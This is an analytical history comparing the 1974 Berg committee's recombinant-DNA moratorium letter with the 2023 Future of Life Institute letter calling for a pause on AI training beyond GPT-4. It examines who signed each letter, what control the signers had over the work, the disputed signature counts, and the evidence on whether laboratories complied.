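The National Library of Medicine writes that Berg convened seven scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Berg counts six besides himself, and Cohen also lists six original members: Baltimore, Nathans, Roblin, Watson, Weissman and Zinder. Most had attended the 1973 meeting on tumour-virus safety. Berg invited Roblin because of an article in *Science* on gene therapy, and Watson because some of the things people wanted to do with viruses had outraged him. Berg also invited Maxine Singer, who could not come.

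The Academy's president had wanted only advice, and Berg says the group had no plan to call for a halt. But Victor McElheny, who covered the story for the *New York Times*, told Distillations that his sources were already talking about an appeal for a moratorium on 10 April. He wrote in Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* that the group met a week later, in Baltimore's office. McElheny was recalling a telephone call from fifty years earlier and may have misremembered it, though the date fits.

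Cohen and Boyer, whose method had caused the alarm, did not attend the meeting, and neither did anyone else who worked on plasmids. Cohen says he had urged Berg to add microbiologists, but that Berg saw no need because the worry was tumour viruses. The day after the meeting, Cohen was at the same institute to give a seminar and ran into Baltimore in an elevator. Baltimore told him the group also wanted to stop all use of antibiotic-resistance genes and plasmids in gene splicing.

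That would have ended Cohen's line of work and almost everyone else's, since he used antibiotic resistance to pick out the bacteria that had taken up a plasmid. He told Baltimore that nobody on the committee had experience with resistance plasmids, and that he saw no danger in a resistance gene the host bacterium already had. Back at Stanford he telephoned Boyer and began drafting a separate public statement. Stanley Falkow, an expert on resistance plasmids, was among those who read the draft and thought it sensible.

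Cohen did not oppose warnings in principle. That winter he had ended the manuscript of the toad paper with a sentence about possible biohazards. The journal's referee, Donald Brown, called the paragraph containing it "ridiculous" and argued that if the authors had something to say about the ethics of such experiments, they should say it. Cohen thought Brown had a point, and he and Boyer removed the sentence.

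Berg heard about the rival statement and suggested that Cohen and Boyer sign the committee's letter instead. Cohen agreed to sign if he could accept its recommendations. After several drafts, the signers asked scientists to defer only experiments that would create new kinds of resistance, and Berg then invited Davis and Hogness to sign as well.

Berg's account differs from Cohen's. Berg recalls that all four men asked to add their names as soon as he brought the outline back to Stanford, and he remembers no great argument. Both men were speaking to the same interviewer more than twenty years later, after being on poor terms for much of that time. The letter's text supports Cohen on the main point, because it exempts combinations of resistance that already exist in nature, the same distinction Cohen made when he sent out his plasmid. Berg may well be right that Davis and Hogness were keen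 to sign.

Berg and Cohen agree on why the extra signers mattered. Berg thought colleagues abroad would take more notice if the people most involved in the work signed. Cohen believes Berg wanted the agreement of the few people who could do the experiments. Getting their signatures meant narrowing the request, but this was probably worthwhile. Cohen and Boyer had been ready to publish their disagreement, and others could easily have ignored a wider deferral that the inventors of the method disputed in print.

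### The plasmid that everyone asked for

Cohen, alone among the signers, also controlled the supply of his plasmid pSC101, which for about a year was the only carrier known to work with the new method. Requests for it began in late 1973, after he and Boyer published, and Berg remembers Cohen telling him of calls from all over the world. One idea in circulation was to put the gene for tetanus toxin into *E. coli*, which would have been a Type 1 experiment. Other callers, according to Time, wanted to do the tumour-virus experiment that Berg had abandoned. Berg asked such people whether they had thought about the danger and found that they had not.

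The letter named experiments that colleagues were proposing at the time, and several of them needed a plasmid from Cohen's lab. Cohen set out his conditions in a covering letter sent with the plasmid. He asked for no signature and would never have gone to court, relying instead on the respect of colleagues who accepted the plasmid on those terms. But he kept a record of who had it, partly so that he could warn them if something went wrong, and on 5 September 1974 he sent Roblin a list.

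Cohen's control over the supply of pSC101 seems to have been limited. In 1973 Hogness wanted the plasmid before Cohen had published, and Cohen put him off. By Cohen's account, Hogness took some without permission, which he later regretted, and Berg, who chaired Hogness's department, was furious at Cohen for refusing a colleague. Cohen gave way a few weeks before publication. The quarrel was about scientific priority, not safety, but it shows that a junior scientist without tenure could hold out for only so long against a powerful department in his own university. The plasmid was also hard to ration because anyone with one sample could grow as much as they liked. Cohen could refuse new requests but could not take back what he had sent.

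When the letter appeared in July 1974, pSC101 was still the practical route for most laboratories, but Cohen's monopoly was also about to end. In October, two groups, Alain Rambach and Pierre Tiollais in France and Noreen and Ken Murray in Britain, published versions of lambda that could carry foreign genes, and Davis's laboratory followed soon afterwards. If the signers had waited until the following spring, Cohen's conditions would have mattered much less.

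### What the Academy's name added

The eleven signed as a committee, on behalf of the Assembly of Life Sciences and with its approval. The Assembly was a division of the National Research Council, which carries out studies for the National Academy of Sciences. Berg's group began as an informal circle of advisers, and the Academy later made it an official committee.

The Academy's endorsement gave the signers no power to forbid anything. The Academy was an advisory body that neither ran the laboratories nor paid for most of their work. The NIH did pay for most of it, but the signers could only ask its director to act. The endorsement did make it harder to dismiss the letter as the opinion of eleven worried men, and it led to the press conference. Cohen heard about the press conference from Berg a day or two beforehand and thought it was a mistake, because the public would assume there was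 a clear and present danger. He blames the announcement for the headlines about a halt to genetic experiments in general. In May, McElheny had written an optimistic front-page story about the same research.

### The work outside their laboratories

The eleven signers, all Americans, could not bind "scientists throughout the world" and did not claim to. Four worked at Stanford and a fifth in San Francisco. They noted that several groups were planning to splice viral, animal and bacterial DNA. Cohen knew of the French and British work on phage lambda.

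Nobody seems to have counted the laboratories that could have done a Type 1 or Type 2 experiment that summer. Cohen's list of plasmid recipients is the closest thing to a count, though it would include people who only wanted to splice harmless genes and would miss any laboratory using another method. Animal viruses were much easier to get than plasmids. When Berg spent a year at the Salk Institute in 1967–68, everybody there was working on SV40 with little more protection than small Plexiglass hoods. Carriers that would copy viral DNA inside bacteria were scarce, and the signers were the main source of them.

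That gave them a good deal of influence over other people's work, but real control only over their own. For the rest, they relied on knowing the people involved. In the Distillations podcast, the zoologist Matthew Cobb says that they could call on everybody to stop because "basically they knew everybody". Berg's list of nearly 200 people for the Asilomar conference suggests the size of the circle, though far fewer than that could splice genes in 1974. Because the field was so small, the objection about eleven Americans is weaker than it looks, though it would have been strong five years later.

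### Who was missing from the list

The absence of microbiologists almost produced a different request, as Cohen's encounter in the elevator showed. The absence was also odd, since one of Berg's reasons for a public letter was that the newcomers to the field were biochemists with poor safety habits. They pipetted viruses by mouth and poured *E. coli* cultures down the drain. When Berg's laboratory tested its staff, almost everyone had antibodies to SV40, which meant the virus had infected them. Microbiologists had known for decades how to avoid this. Cohen and Boyer, the two signers who had published experiments with resistance plasmids, were on the list because Cohen had complained. Zinder knew bacteria and their viruses well but had never worked with resistance plasmids.

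No technicians or students signed either. Yet when technicians and dishwashers in Berg's department at Stanford became uneasy about SV40 around 1970, he built a separate laboratory with filtered air for the virus. Mertz and Annie Chang, who had done much of the bench work, did not sign. Because Singer could not attend, all eleven signers were men.

These people had no control over the experiments, so leaving them out did not weaken the promise to stop. It did affect which risks the signers thought justified stopping. Jonathan Beckwith, one of the Harvard biologists who had isolated a gene in 1969, belonged to the activist group Science for the People and worried about eugenics and weapons. The committee considered only the risk of infection. Berg accepts the criticism that this narrowed the debate. He says he and his colleagues saw a public health problem, and he thinks this reduces any credit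 they deserve for high ethical standards.

### Second thoughts

Watson changed his mind first, and most completely. He fully supported a warning at the April meeting, but by the Asilomar conference ten months later he argued that the signers had been wrong to raise the alarm. Berg's cynical explanation is that Watson had worked out what secure facilities would cost Cold Spring Harbor. Berg admits that Watson would never have agreed with this, and Watson may simply have come to think the risk was small. According to an article in Distillations magazine, Watson later called the moratorium "a silly emotional response which we as scientists should all be ashamed of".

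Cohen voted against the consensus statement at Asilomar. In 1995 he said he found it distressing that the signers had acted on entirely conjectural dangers, when none of them would have published a scientific paper on that basis. He added that they had all believed at the time that they were doing a good thing. Berg says that Hogness also came to think the whole exercise stupid. No other signer is on record as having changed their mind in this way.

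In 1977 Berg wrote to a senator that the public controversy had become "nightmarish and disastrous" for him and many colleagues. In his 1997 interviews he called many of the fears of 1971 ridiculous because no evidence supported them. Still, Cohen, who had little reason to flatter him, believed that Berg always thought the moratorium was right because it showed that scientists could police themselves.

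## The signers of 2023 and their power over large training runs

Any biologist who ran a laboratory in 1974 could forbid a gene-splicing experiment there. In 2023, only a few companies could pay for a training run larger than GPT-4's, and only a handful of their executives could stop one. More than 30,000 people have signed the Future of Life Institute's letter, but apparently none of those executives has.

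### How the institute gathered names

The researchers who had advised the institute on the text included two of the best known in the field. Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, had founded the Montreal research institute Mila. Stuart Russell, of Berkeley, had co-written the standard textbook on AI. The staff approached other people individually and asked only for their signatures. Struckman and Kupiec, two MIT students, write in *Why They're Worried* (2023) that the institute had signatures from hundreds of leading researchers and people in industry before the letter came out. The people approached this way could sign or decline, but unlike Cohen in 1974, they could not get the text changed first.

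The institute also put a form on its website that anyone could sign. At first the form did not verify signers. On 29 March, a commenter in Stein-Perlman's (2023) Effective Altruism Forum thread, *FLI open letter*, complained about this and noted that the institute had by then added an email check.

By that time, false names had appeared on the list. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, were both near the top for a while. Gorrell writes in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* that he asked the institute about them. Anthony Aguirre, one of its leaders, replied that both signatures were fake and that the staff had removed them and tightened their checks. Altman's name then appeared a second time, and the rapper Ja Rule's seems to have appeared at the top of the list. Other pranksters signed as Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, and Xi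 Jinping, the Chinese president. LeCun said on Twitter that he did not support the letter.

Altman and Xi would have been useful signers because either could have halted large training runs, Altman at OpenAI and Xi across China. None of the genuine signers seems to have had that power.

The institute kept collecting signatures but stopped displaying new ones until its staff could check them. According to VICE's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess*, the institute said it had verified every signer through direct communication, but in a notice on the letter's page it claimed this only for signatures near the top. The first few dozen names are therefore more reliable than the hundreds of names and job titles below them.

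### Why the counts disagree

The Decoder, a technology news site, counted 1,125 signers when the letter came out. On 31 March the institute claimed more than 1,800 chief executives and more than 1,500 professors, or over 3,300 people unless many were both. The next day, The Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'*, citing the Guardian, still put the total at about 1,800. The gap probably arose because the institute hid new names until they were checked, so reporters could count only the names on display, while staff could count them all.

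VICE reported more than 30,000 signatures, apparently in the first week. In May, Struckman and Kupiec wrote that the letter had gathered over 50,000 in less than two months. By September, The Guardian (2023) was again reporting "more than 30,000". The highest figure may include every form submitted, and the lower ones may be what remained after the staff removed false, duplicate and unconfirmed entries. This is a guess, since the two students do not give a source for their number.

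The official count has also fallen. The letter's page on the Future of Life Institute website showed 33,705 signatures on 23 February 2026, and by 3 August the institute's figure was 31,810. The page invites people to write in if their names appear by mistake, but 1,895 such requests in under six months would be surprising, so a second clean-up of the list seems more likely.

The signers' control over large training runs depended on who they were and hardly at all on whether there were 1,125 of them or 50,000, so the affiliations beside their names are more useful than the total.

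### Heads of companies that could train beyond GPT-4

Two copies of the early list preserve those affiliations. EMSNow's *Open Letter from Technologists with Plea to Pause AI Training* reproduces the first 28 names. Careersettler's *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023), an anonymous blog post, has 837 entries. It lists Craig Peters, the head of Getty Images, twice and gives one signer the biography of a retired American senator who signed separately.

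OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 when the letter appeared. Google, which owned the laboratory DeepMind, certainly had the chips and staff to train a more powerful model. Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, a start-up founded by former OpenAI researchers, plausibly did too. The 837 entries do not include the head of any of these companies. VICE reported that nobody from OpenAI had signed.

Careersettler's copy covers only a small part of the final list, so it cannot rule out a later signature. But the institute had good reason to publicise one, and reporters are unlikely to have missed it. Fortune (2023) is also evidence against one. It reports that the signers of the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI, released on 30 May, included "many leading players who sat out the previous open letter", with Altman at the top. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's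 chief executive, Dario Amodei, did sign a statement in July 2026 asking the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown.

Even a chief executive's signature might not have been enough to pause a company's training runs. Berg could shelve an experiment without asking anyone, whereas the head of a company has to consider its board and investors. In the forum thread, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller, who had signed, first claimed that American law obliges companies to put quarterly profits ahead of human survival, but withdrew the claim when another commenter questioned it. A third commenter thought that companies have no duty to maximise short-term profits, but that shareholders would soon replace a board that gave up too much money. None of them claimed to be an expert on company law, but the third commenter's account seems a fair description of the pressure on an executive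 who paused alone.

### Heads of smaller developers

Two heads of AI companies were near the top of the list of signers. Emad Mostaque ran Stability AI, best known for the image generator Stable Diffusion, and Connor Leahy ran Conjecture, a small AI safety company. Both could have cancelled a training run at their own companies. But neither company had released a language model close to GPT-4, so the request did not yet affect their work.

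Mostaque also hedged. He told one reporter that it was time to put commercial priorities aside and pause for everyone's good. On Twitter he wrote that he did not think a six-month pause was the best idea, though he found "some interesting things in that letter". His position resembled that of Hogness, who signed the 1974 request although his own fruit-fly work fell outside it. But Hogness could have started a forbidden experiment with materials from a nearby colleague, while Mostaque would have needed far more money and chips to start a training run that the letter covered.

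The institute's figure of 1,800 chief executives overstates industry support for the letter. Careersettler's copy includes the heads of a coliving business, a maker of electric aircraft and the Antarctic Science Foundation, none of whom had training runs to stop.

### Employees of the leading laboratories

DeepMind is the only leading laboratory with employees among the first 28 signers. The three, Victoria Krakovna, Zachary Kenton and Ramana Kumar, were all research scientists. Krakovna also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, so her signature is weaker evidence that the letter had won support inside DeepMind.

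Further down Careersettler's copy, four people gave Google as their employer, six gave Microsoft (one of whom describes himself elsewhere on the list as a former employee) and three gave Meta. With the DeepMind researchers, that makes 16 people in 837 entries, or about 2%. Most were software engineers or data scientists. The most relevant title belonged to Christopher Reardon, who led design for responsible AI at Meta. Nobody gave a title that suggests authority over the training of a large language model. The institute may not have checked the names this far down.

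An employee could apply real pressure by arguing with colleagues, refusing to work on a run or resigning, and signing in public took some courage when the employer had not endorsed the appeal. But one engineer's refusal would not have stopped a run with a large team behind it. Mertz was in a similar position in 1971, when Berg decided the fate of an experiment that was largely hers. No student or technician signed the 1974 letter, whereas the people with authority over training runs did not sign the 2023 letter.

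People who had left OpenAI did sign, including Elon Musk, who had helped found it. Phillip Isola, an MIT computer scientist, had spent a year there as a visiting researcher, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield had advised the company on policy.

### Academics and public figures

Professors made up a large part of the early list. Some were major figures in AI, such as Andrew Barto, who helped pioneer reinforcement learning, which trains systems by reward. Many others worked in fields such as astronomy, chemistry or philosophy. None of them could have trained a rival to GPT-4 in a university department, so they had no such training run to give up.

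Some signers, however, had influence, and a few had a good deal. Bengio told a press conference on 29 March that governments needed the six months to understand and audit the systems. Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch, signed, and his organisation later supplied the best public estimates of how much compute GPT-4 had used. Ian Hogarth, an investor and co-author of an annual report on AI, also signed, and later in 2023 he became chair of a British government taskforce on the most advanced models. These signers could affect what governments knew and did about large training runs, but they could not stop one themselves.

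Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, historian Yuval Noah Harari and former presidential candidate Andrew Yang had even less to do with the work, but they brought publicity. Computer scientist Ricardo Baeza-Yates told Struckman and Kupiec that he signed partly because he expected a letter with such names at the top to reach the public.

### Elon Musk and the founding of xAI

Musk was third on the list, as the head of SpaceX, Tesla and Twitter. He did not mention X.AI Corporation, now known as xAI. Dawn's *Elon Musk forms artificial intelligence company* cites a Nevada filing showing that the company was formed on 9 March 2023. According to BW Businessworld, Musk was its only listed director.

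On 9 March 2023, 13 days before the date on the letter, Musk set up a company to compete with OpenAI. He probably signed the letter between five and 20 days after that. Its text asks for a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI released on 14 March, and newspapers were reporting his signature on the 29th.

When the public found out in mid-April, Musk had bought thousands of processors and was hiring engineers, some from the leading laboratories. Critics already suspected his motives. In the forum thread, a commenter quoted a Forbes article recalling that Musk had left OpenAI in 2018, reportedly after Altman and the board refused to let him take it over. The article suggested that he was now using the institute to voice worries about a company that had overtaken him. Musk had given the institute $10 million in 2015, according to VICE.

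This has some merit. A pause would have held up OpenAI while Musk assembled a rival, and it would not have held him back at first, since xAI had no model. But the benefit would have been modest, because six months is a short time to hire a team, install the chips and match GPT-4. The institute made the same point in its FAQ, arguing that other countries could not catch up during the pause. Musk had also donated money for work on AI risk eight years before he founded xAI. The commenter who quoted Forbes, himself a signer, gave Musk's rivalry with OpenAI perhaps 20% of the credit for the letter's existence, with a wide margin of error. The institute's account of the drafting gives Musk no part in it.

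In March 2023, Musk did not control any training run that the request covered, but he was about to control xAI, which would want to carry one out. His signature could have had a practical effect if he had promised that xAI would observe the same limit. Berg, by contrast, had stopped his own experiment more than two years before he asked anyone else to.

### What the signers expected

Most of what is known about the signers' reasons comes from a paper Struckman and Kupiec wrote for an MIT course in the spring of 2023. They emailed the first hundred signers with public addresses and nearly every early signer from MIT, sending 143 emails in all. They received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 signers. The rest could fill in a form.

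The paper is not peer-reviewed, and its sample was self-selected. People at MIT were more likely to be asked, and people with mixed feelings may have been keener to reply because they had something to explain. Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge an "exceptionally small sample size and unabashed sampling bias". They let interviewees approve how the paper represented them, so misquotation is less of a worry.

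Almost none of these signers had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that anyone on the list had expected one. Some did want a pause, and the neuroethicist Peter Reiner thought it would be particularly wise to give everybody a chance to breathe. But several disagreed with the letter's text. Baeza-Yates thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", and one anonymous signer had not read the whole letter.

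Most of the dated interviews took place between late April and early May, when it was fairly clear that the companies had not agreed to stop, so some signers may have remembered being more sceptical than they were in March. The same doubt applies to Max Tegmark, the physicist and president of the institute, who told the Guardian that September that he had never expected the letter to stop the companies. Still, his account matches the signers', which is telling even if hindsight shaped both.

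These signers mainly wanted to draw attention to the issue. Vardi valued the letter as the first public statement by many technology leaders, including some from industry, that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted regulators to act because he thought a thousand signatures would make no difference by themselves. Reiner hoped the letter would give companies cover for being cautious. He believed they had slowed down but conceded that it was impossible to know.

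The signers also disagreed about the danger. James Koppel, who trains software engineers, thought that nobody could safely develop anything more powerful than GPT-4, because even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity was too much. Vardi was more worried about fraud, misinformation and lost jobs. Everyone the students heard from thought AI development was going too fast.

A signature in 2023 therefore meant much less than one in 1974. The biologists had made a promise about their own work, whereas Vardi could sign a text he largely rejected because signing did not require him to do anything. That was sensible for someone who wanted a public argument about AI, but it makes the number of signatures weak evidence of how many people supported the pause, and no evidence of how many would carry it out.

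### Reasons for refusing or objecting

Gates, whose false signature the institute had removed, said in an early April interview that he did not think asking one particular group to pause would solve the challenges. The institute had asked all laboratories to stop, so his remark makes more sense as a doubt about whether the others would stop if the leaders did.

LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman had backed OpenAI and helped found another AI developer, so he had money at stake. In September he dismissed the letter as virtue signalling with no real effect. Several of the signers Struckman and Kupiec interviewed would have agreed that the letter was never likely to stop a training run, but not that publicity was worthless.

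Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risk that advanced AI poses to humanity, refused to sign the letter because he thought its request was too weak. He argued in Time that the halt should be indefinite, because it might take decades to learn how to make a highly intelligent system pursue the goals its makers intend, and a system that pursued other goals could kill everyone. Nate Soares, the institute's executive director, did sign.

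Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, objected from the opposite side. She and the linguist Emily Bender had co-written the letter's first reference, a 2021 paper on the dangers of ever-larger language models. Bender complained that the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter, had misused the paper. She and Gebru were concerned about the power of the companies, the damage to public information and the energy the models consumed, not about AI that was "too powerful". Gebru found it ironic to call for a pause on anything beyond GPT-4 without addressing GPT-4's own problems, including the poor pay of African workers who helped build such systems.

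Two other researchers made related points to VICE or on Twitter. Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, wanted more openness about language models' training data and laws on where companies could use the models. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, feared that exaggerated claims about the models would lead companies to lock them down, making it harder for outsiders to find security flaws.

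The Future of Life Institute replied in its FAQ that it also cared about present harms and that the two concerns were compatible. The signers' words partly support this. Winfield, for example, was angry about the treatment of content moderators in poorer countries. But Gebru's objection to the request itself is still a good one, because a pause on new models would have left every harm she listed in place. If anything, it would have given GPT-4 six more months without a stronger competitor.

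The institute faced its critics after publication, when it could only explain itself, whereas Berg had won over Cohen and Boyer beforehand. But Gebru, Bender and Yudkowsky, unlike Cohen and Boyer, controlled none of the work in question. They could weaken the letter's standing, though they had no more power over a training run than most of its signers. The companies that had that power were slower to comment. Fortune (2023) had no comment from OpenAI, Microsoft or Google when it reported the letter on 29 March.

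### The two lists side by side

The signers of 2023 also lacked the kind of endorsement that the National Academy of Sciences gave in 1974. The Future of Life Institute, a private non-profit, had no authority over the leading laboratories, did not fund their work, and had no funder like the NIH to appeal to. The letter listed signers' employers only to identify the signers. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scholarly society that might have given a similar endorsement, published its own open letter soon afterwards.

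The 1974 figures below count the laboratories the signers directed. For 2023, the test is whether a signer could stop the training of a system more powerful than GPT-4.

| | 1974 letter | 2023 letter |
|---|---|---|
| Number of signers | 11 | 1,125 at publication, 31,810 on the letter's page in August 2026 |
| Role in drafting | Seven formed the original group. Cohen and Boyer had the request narrowed before they signed, and Davis and Hogness joined last | The institute's staff wrote it. Bengio, Russell and the heads of several non-profit organisations advised, and the other signers only signed |
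| Share directing the work in question | Three (Berg, Cohen and Boyer) could do the experiments and were working in that direction. Five more ran a laboratory or institution that had some of the materials | None among the 837 entries in Careersettler's copy. Musk directed a new company that had no model yet |
| Institutional backing | The National Academy of Sciences, through its Assembly of Life Sciences | The Future of Life Institute, with no endorsement from any leading laboratory |

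## What laboratories did after the 1974 letter

The signers could answer only for their own laboratories. In July 1974, other scientists who could splice genes had to decide whether to follow a request that carried no penalty. According to the National Library of Medicine, many scientists protested, but the moratorium "was universally observed". This is probably close to the truth for university laboratories that published their work, though the evidence is thinner than the wording suggests. If a laboratory worked in secret, hardly anyone outside it could have known whether it complied.

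### Where the claim comes from

Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is just as firm that scientists universally heeded the moratorium although nobody enforced it. She relies mainly on Berg, who wrote with Maxine Singer in 1995 that scientists had observed it universally despite widespread consternation, and who published almost the same sentence under his own name in 2004. The National Library of Medicine uses the same phrase on a website that presents Berg's papers, and gives no source for it. These accounts therefore probably agree because they all repeat Berg's testimony.

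Berg was well placed to know whether scientists had observed the moratorium. He had chaired the committee, knew most of the people who could do the experiments, and spent the following months organising a meeting for them, so he would probably have heard if a colleague had gone ahead. But he also had a stake in the answer, because he believed the moratorium had won scientists the public's trust, and neither he nor Singer explained how they had checked. An opinion article reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society has the same weakness, stating that the suspension "worked" without elaborating.

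The National Library of Medicine calls the 1974 moratorium the first in the history of science. Time magazine cited one earlier case of scientists policing themselves this way. In 1939, a few physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that might help Germany. They did not ask anyone to stop experimenting, so the Library may be right.

### What would count as evidence

The best evidence that an experiment was deferred is a statement from the scientist who put it off, preferably one with no reason to make the moratorium look good. An order from a funder or an employer is also useful, although it doesn't prove that anyone obeyed it. Reports of breaches would be evidence against compliance. A lack of such reports supports compliance only to the extent that a breach was likely to become known.

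A biologist who spliced SV40 genes into a plasmid in October 1974 could not have claimed credit for the work without revealing that she had broken the moratorium. Waiting to publish until it ended would not have helped much, because the rules that replaced it were still strict about viral DNA, and a paper submitted in the spring of 1975 would have raised questions about when she had done the experiment.

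The absence of published results is therefore fairly good evidence that nobody did such an experiment hoping to get credit for it. It is much weaker evidence that nobody tried one, failed and left the work unpublished, and it is no evidence about military laboratories that never meant to publish.

### Experiments that waited

James Watson is the most useful witness to compliance with the moratorium because he came to despise it and had nothing to gain by pretending he had gone along with it. In an interview that Grace quotes, he recalled being depressed about Asilomar because he could not see when his laboratory would be able to start its experiments. "I just thought about regulations, not about science," he said. He had wondered whether the delay would last six months or several years, and it lasted about two.

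Watson did not say which experiments he meant. Type 2 experiments are the most likely, since Cold Spring Harbor was a centre for research on tumour viruses. The moratorium lasted only seven months, so most of the two-year delay he complained about came from the rules that followed it.

Grace writes that scientists had important experiments on hold, and besides Watson's she cites the one Berg had dropped in the winter of 1971–72. Berg's is a weaker example, since he would presumably have left it alone without the letter. Better examples are the people who had asked Cohen for his plasmid so they could put tumour-virus genes into bacteria. They needed only the plasmid, and apparently none of them published such an experiment during the moratorium. It is hard to say how much of this was due to the letter, because Cohen already supplied the plasmid on condition that nobody used it for tumour viruses.

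Nobody seems to have listed the experiments that scientists deferred, and few of those scientists are named on record, partly because few people could do the work at all. A laboratory without a plasmid, or without anyone who knew how to use one, did not really hold back, even if its head approved of the letter.

### Work that carried on

In the autumn of 1974, a laboratory could splice genes from a fly or a toad without breaking that year's agreement. *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010), a case study for teaching ethics, therefore overstates the agreement's scope when it says that leading experimenters agreed to suspend their work with recombinant DNA.

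Hogness, who had signed the letter, did that kind of work. In December 1974, during the moratorium, his group published a paper in *Cell* on mapping fruit-fly chromosomes using pieces of fly DNA grown in plasmids. The French and British groups working on lambda also went ahead. They were building tools that others could later use for the deferred experiments, but the letter did not discourage this.

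Other scientists were planning new work. Aaron Shatkin and Donald Brown, who would lead working groups at Asilomar, wrote to colleagues asking what could go wrong with experiments in their areas. The historian Sheldon Krimsky, who wrote *Genetic Alchemy*, sorted the letters that scientists exchanged between September 1974 and February 1975 into eight kinds of risk. Two were tumour viruses and drug resistance. Most of the others, such as new plant diseases and disturbed biochemical cycles, concerned work that the signers of the 1974 letter had not asked anyone to defer.

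One such plan was to give *E. coli* the genes for digesting cellulose, the tough part of plants that people cannot digest. Chakrabarty, who proposed it, hoped that with such bacteria in the gut, people in hungry countries could live on foods that now pass through them. The microbiologist Roy Curtiss replied, then changed his mind and wrote again four days later. He reasoned that if bacteria consumed the roughage in people's diets, bowel disease, including cancer, might become more common. Cellulose genes confer no drug resistance, make no toxin and do not come from an animal virus, so neither Type 1 nor Type 2 included the plan, even though it alarmed Curtiss.

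According to Grace, the signers kept their list of experiments to defer short, partly to improve the chance that others would accept it. A biologist could honour the request and still use the new method on most of the questions that interested her, which makes the laboratories' compliance easier to believe but less impressive.

Commercial activity also continued. According to Yi, Stanford University applied in November 1974 for a patent on the basic technique that Cohen had developed with Boyer of the University of California, arguing that a patent would help ensure the technique was used safely.

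### What funders and governments did

On 18 July 1974, the day of the press conference, NIH director Robert Stone announced that he would act promptly on the committee's recommendations. Berg and Baltimore soon discussed with Leon Jacobs of the NIH how to pay for an international conference. The NIH contracted with the National Academy of Sciences, so the organisers answered to the Academy, which reported to the NIH.

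The advisory committee that the NIH set up in October 1974 first met on 28 February 1975, the day after the Asilomar conference closed, so it did none of its work during the moratorium.

American scientists had reason to consider how the NIH, their main funder, would view their experiments. Norton Zinder, one of the signers, recalled in 1975 that the scientific panels reviewing grant applications had been flagging proposals to work with tumour viruses. An applicant who proposed a Type 2 experiment in autumn 1974 would have had to describe it to reviewers who had very likely read the letter. This put pressure on applicants but fell well short of an order, and a laboratory that already had funding could have avoided it.

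In Britain, the Medical Research Council went further and instructed the staff of its laboratories, who included many of the country's molecular biologists, to observe the moratorium. The government's advisers on research funding also set up a working party under the botanist Lord Ashby to weigh the benefits and hazards of the new techniques. The working party reported in January 1975 that the work should continue with suitable precautions, a month before the participants at Asilomar reached much the same view.

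The record for the rest of Europe is thinner. European biologists could read the letter in *Nature*, some of them went to Asilomar, and other countries' counterparts to the NIH later issued their own guidelines. This suggests that they took the matter seriously, but it does not establish what each laboratory in Paris or Zurich was doing in November 1974. Without that evidence, the claim that laboratories "universally" observed the moratorium is not established.

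### The arguments against the moratorium

Baltimore had worried beforehand that such a small group might fail to bring about a moratorium, because there was no precedent for one. The reaction to the letter partly justified his worry. Richard Roblin remembered that some people opposed a moratorium purely on philosophical grounds. They regarded freedom of inquiry as absolute, so even good evidence of danger would not have persuaded them.

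Bernard Davis, a bacterial physiologist at Harvard Medical School, raised the most substantial scientific objection with Berg in September 1974. He argued that bacteria constantly swap DNA in nature, including in the human gut. If any of the new combinations gave a bacterium an advantage over its competitors, evolution would have spread that combination long ago. He concluded that bacteria made in the laboratory would die out in the wild and put only the people who handled them at risk.

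Davis was guessing about how often DNA moves between species, but his guess was good, since Berg said in 2015 that cells and microbes constantly take up foreign DNA. Renato Dulbecco, a virologist at the Imperial Cancer Research Fund in London, argued along similar lines that laboratory *E. coli* would soon disappear from anyone who swallowed it, and bacteria carrying a plasmid would disappear even faster. He concluded that the new hybrids needed only the same precautions as ordinary tumour viruses.

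Davis's argument is weaker for Type 1 experiments, which involve antibiotic resistance. A bacterium that resists tetracycline has a large advantage in a patient taking the drug. Bacteria with a combination of resistances that evolution had never favoured before 1940 might thrive in a modern hospital. Davis's argument also did not rule out the risk to laboratory staff, and Berg had first hesitated out of concern for his own staff.

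Irving Crawford called the letter and the planned meeting "an open invitation for the establishment of a burgeoning bureaucracy". He had a point, since the NIH's advisory committee was still at work forty years later, long after most biologists had stopped worrying about the experiments that led to it. Arthur Galston, a plant biologist, feared that an experiment of this kind would one day go badly wrong, but said he would hate to see a world that enforced a ban on such experiments.

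These critics argued with Berg and his colleagues, but none seems to have announced that he would carry on regardless. An open refusal would have been easy to notice and would have given others an excuse not to comply.

### Reports of breaches

Grace reports no breach of the 1974 request, although she draws on Krimsky's history and on her own interviews with Berg and Baltimore. Boyer and Cohen had the best motive to report one. Boyer called the Asilomar conference a nightmare, and Cohen said it had turned a scientific issue into "a sort of witch hunt". If either had known that a supporter of the moratorium was quietly ignoring it, he would have had a strong argument, but neither makes that accusation in the recollections that Grace collects.

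The best-known violation in the field came after the moratorium and broke the NIH guidelines. At the beginning of March 1977, Axel Ullrich and his colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, learned that they had violated the guidelines by cloning the rat insulin gene in a plasmid that had received only provisional approval. The moratorium had ended two years earlier and had not covered animal genes like this one.

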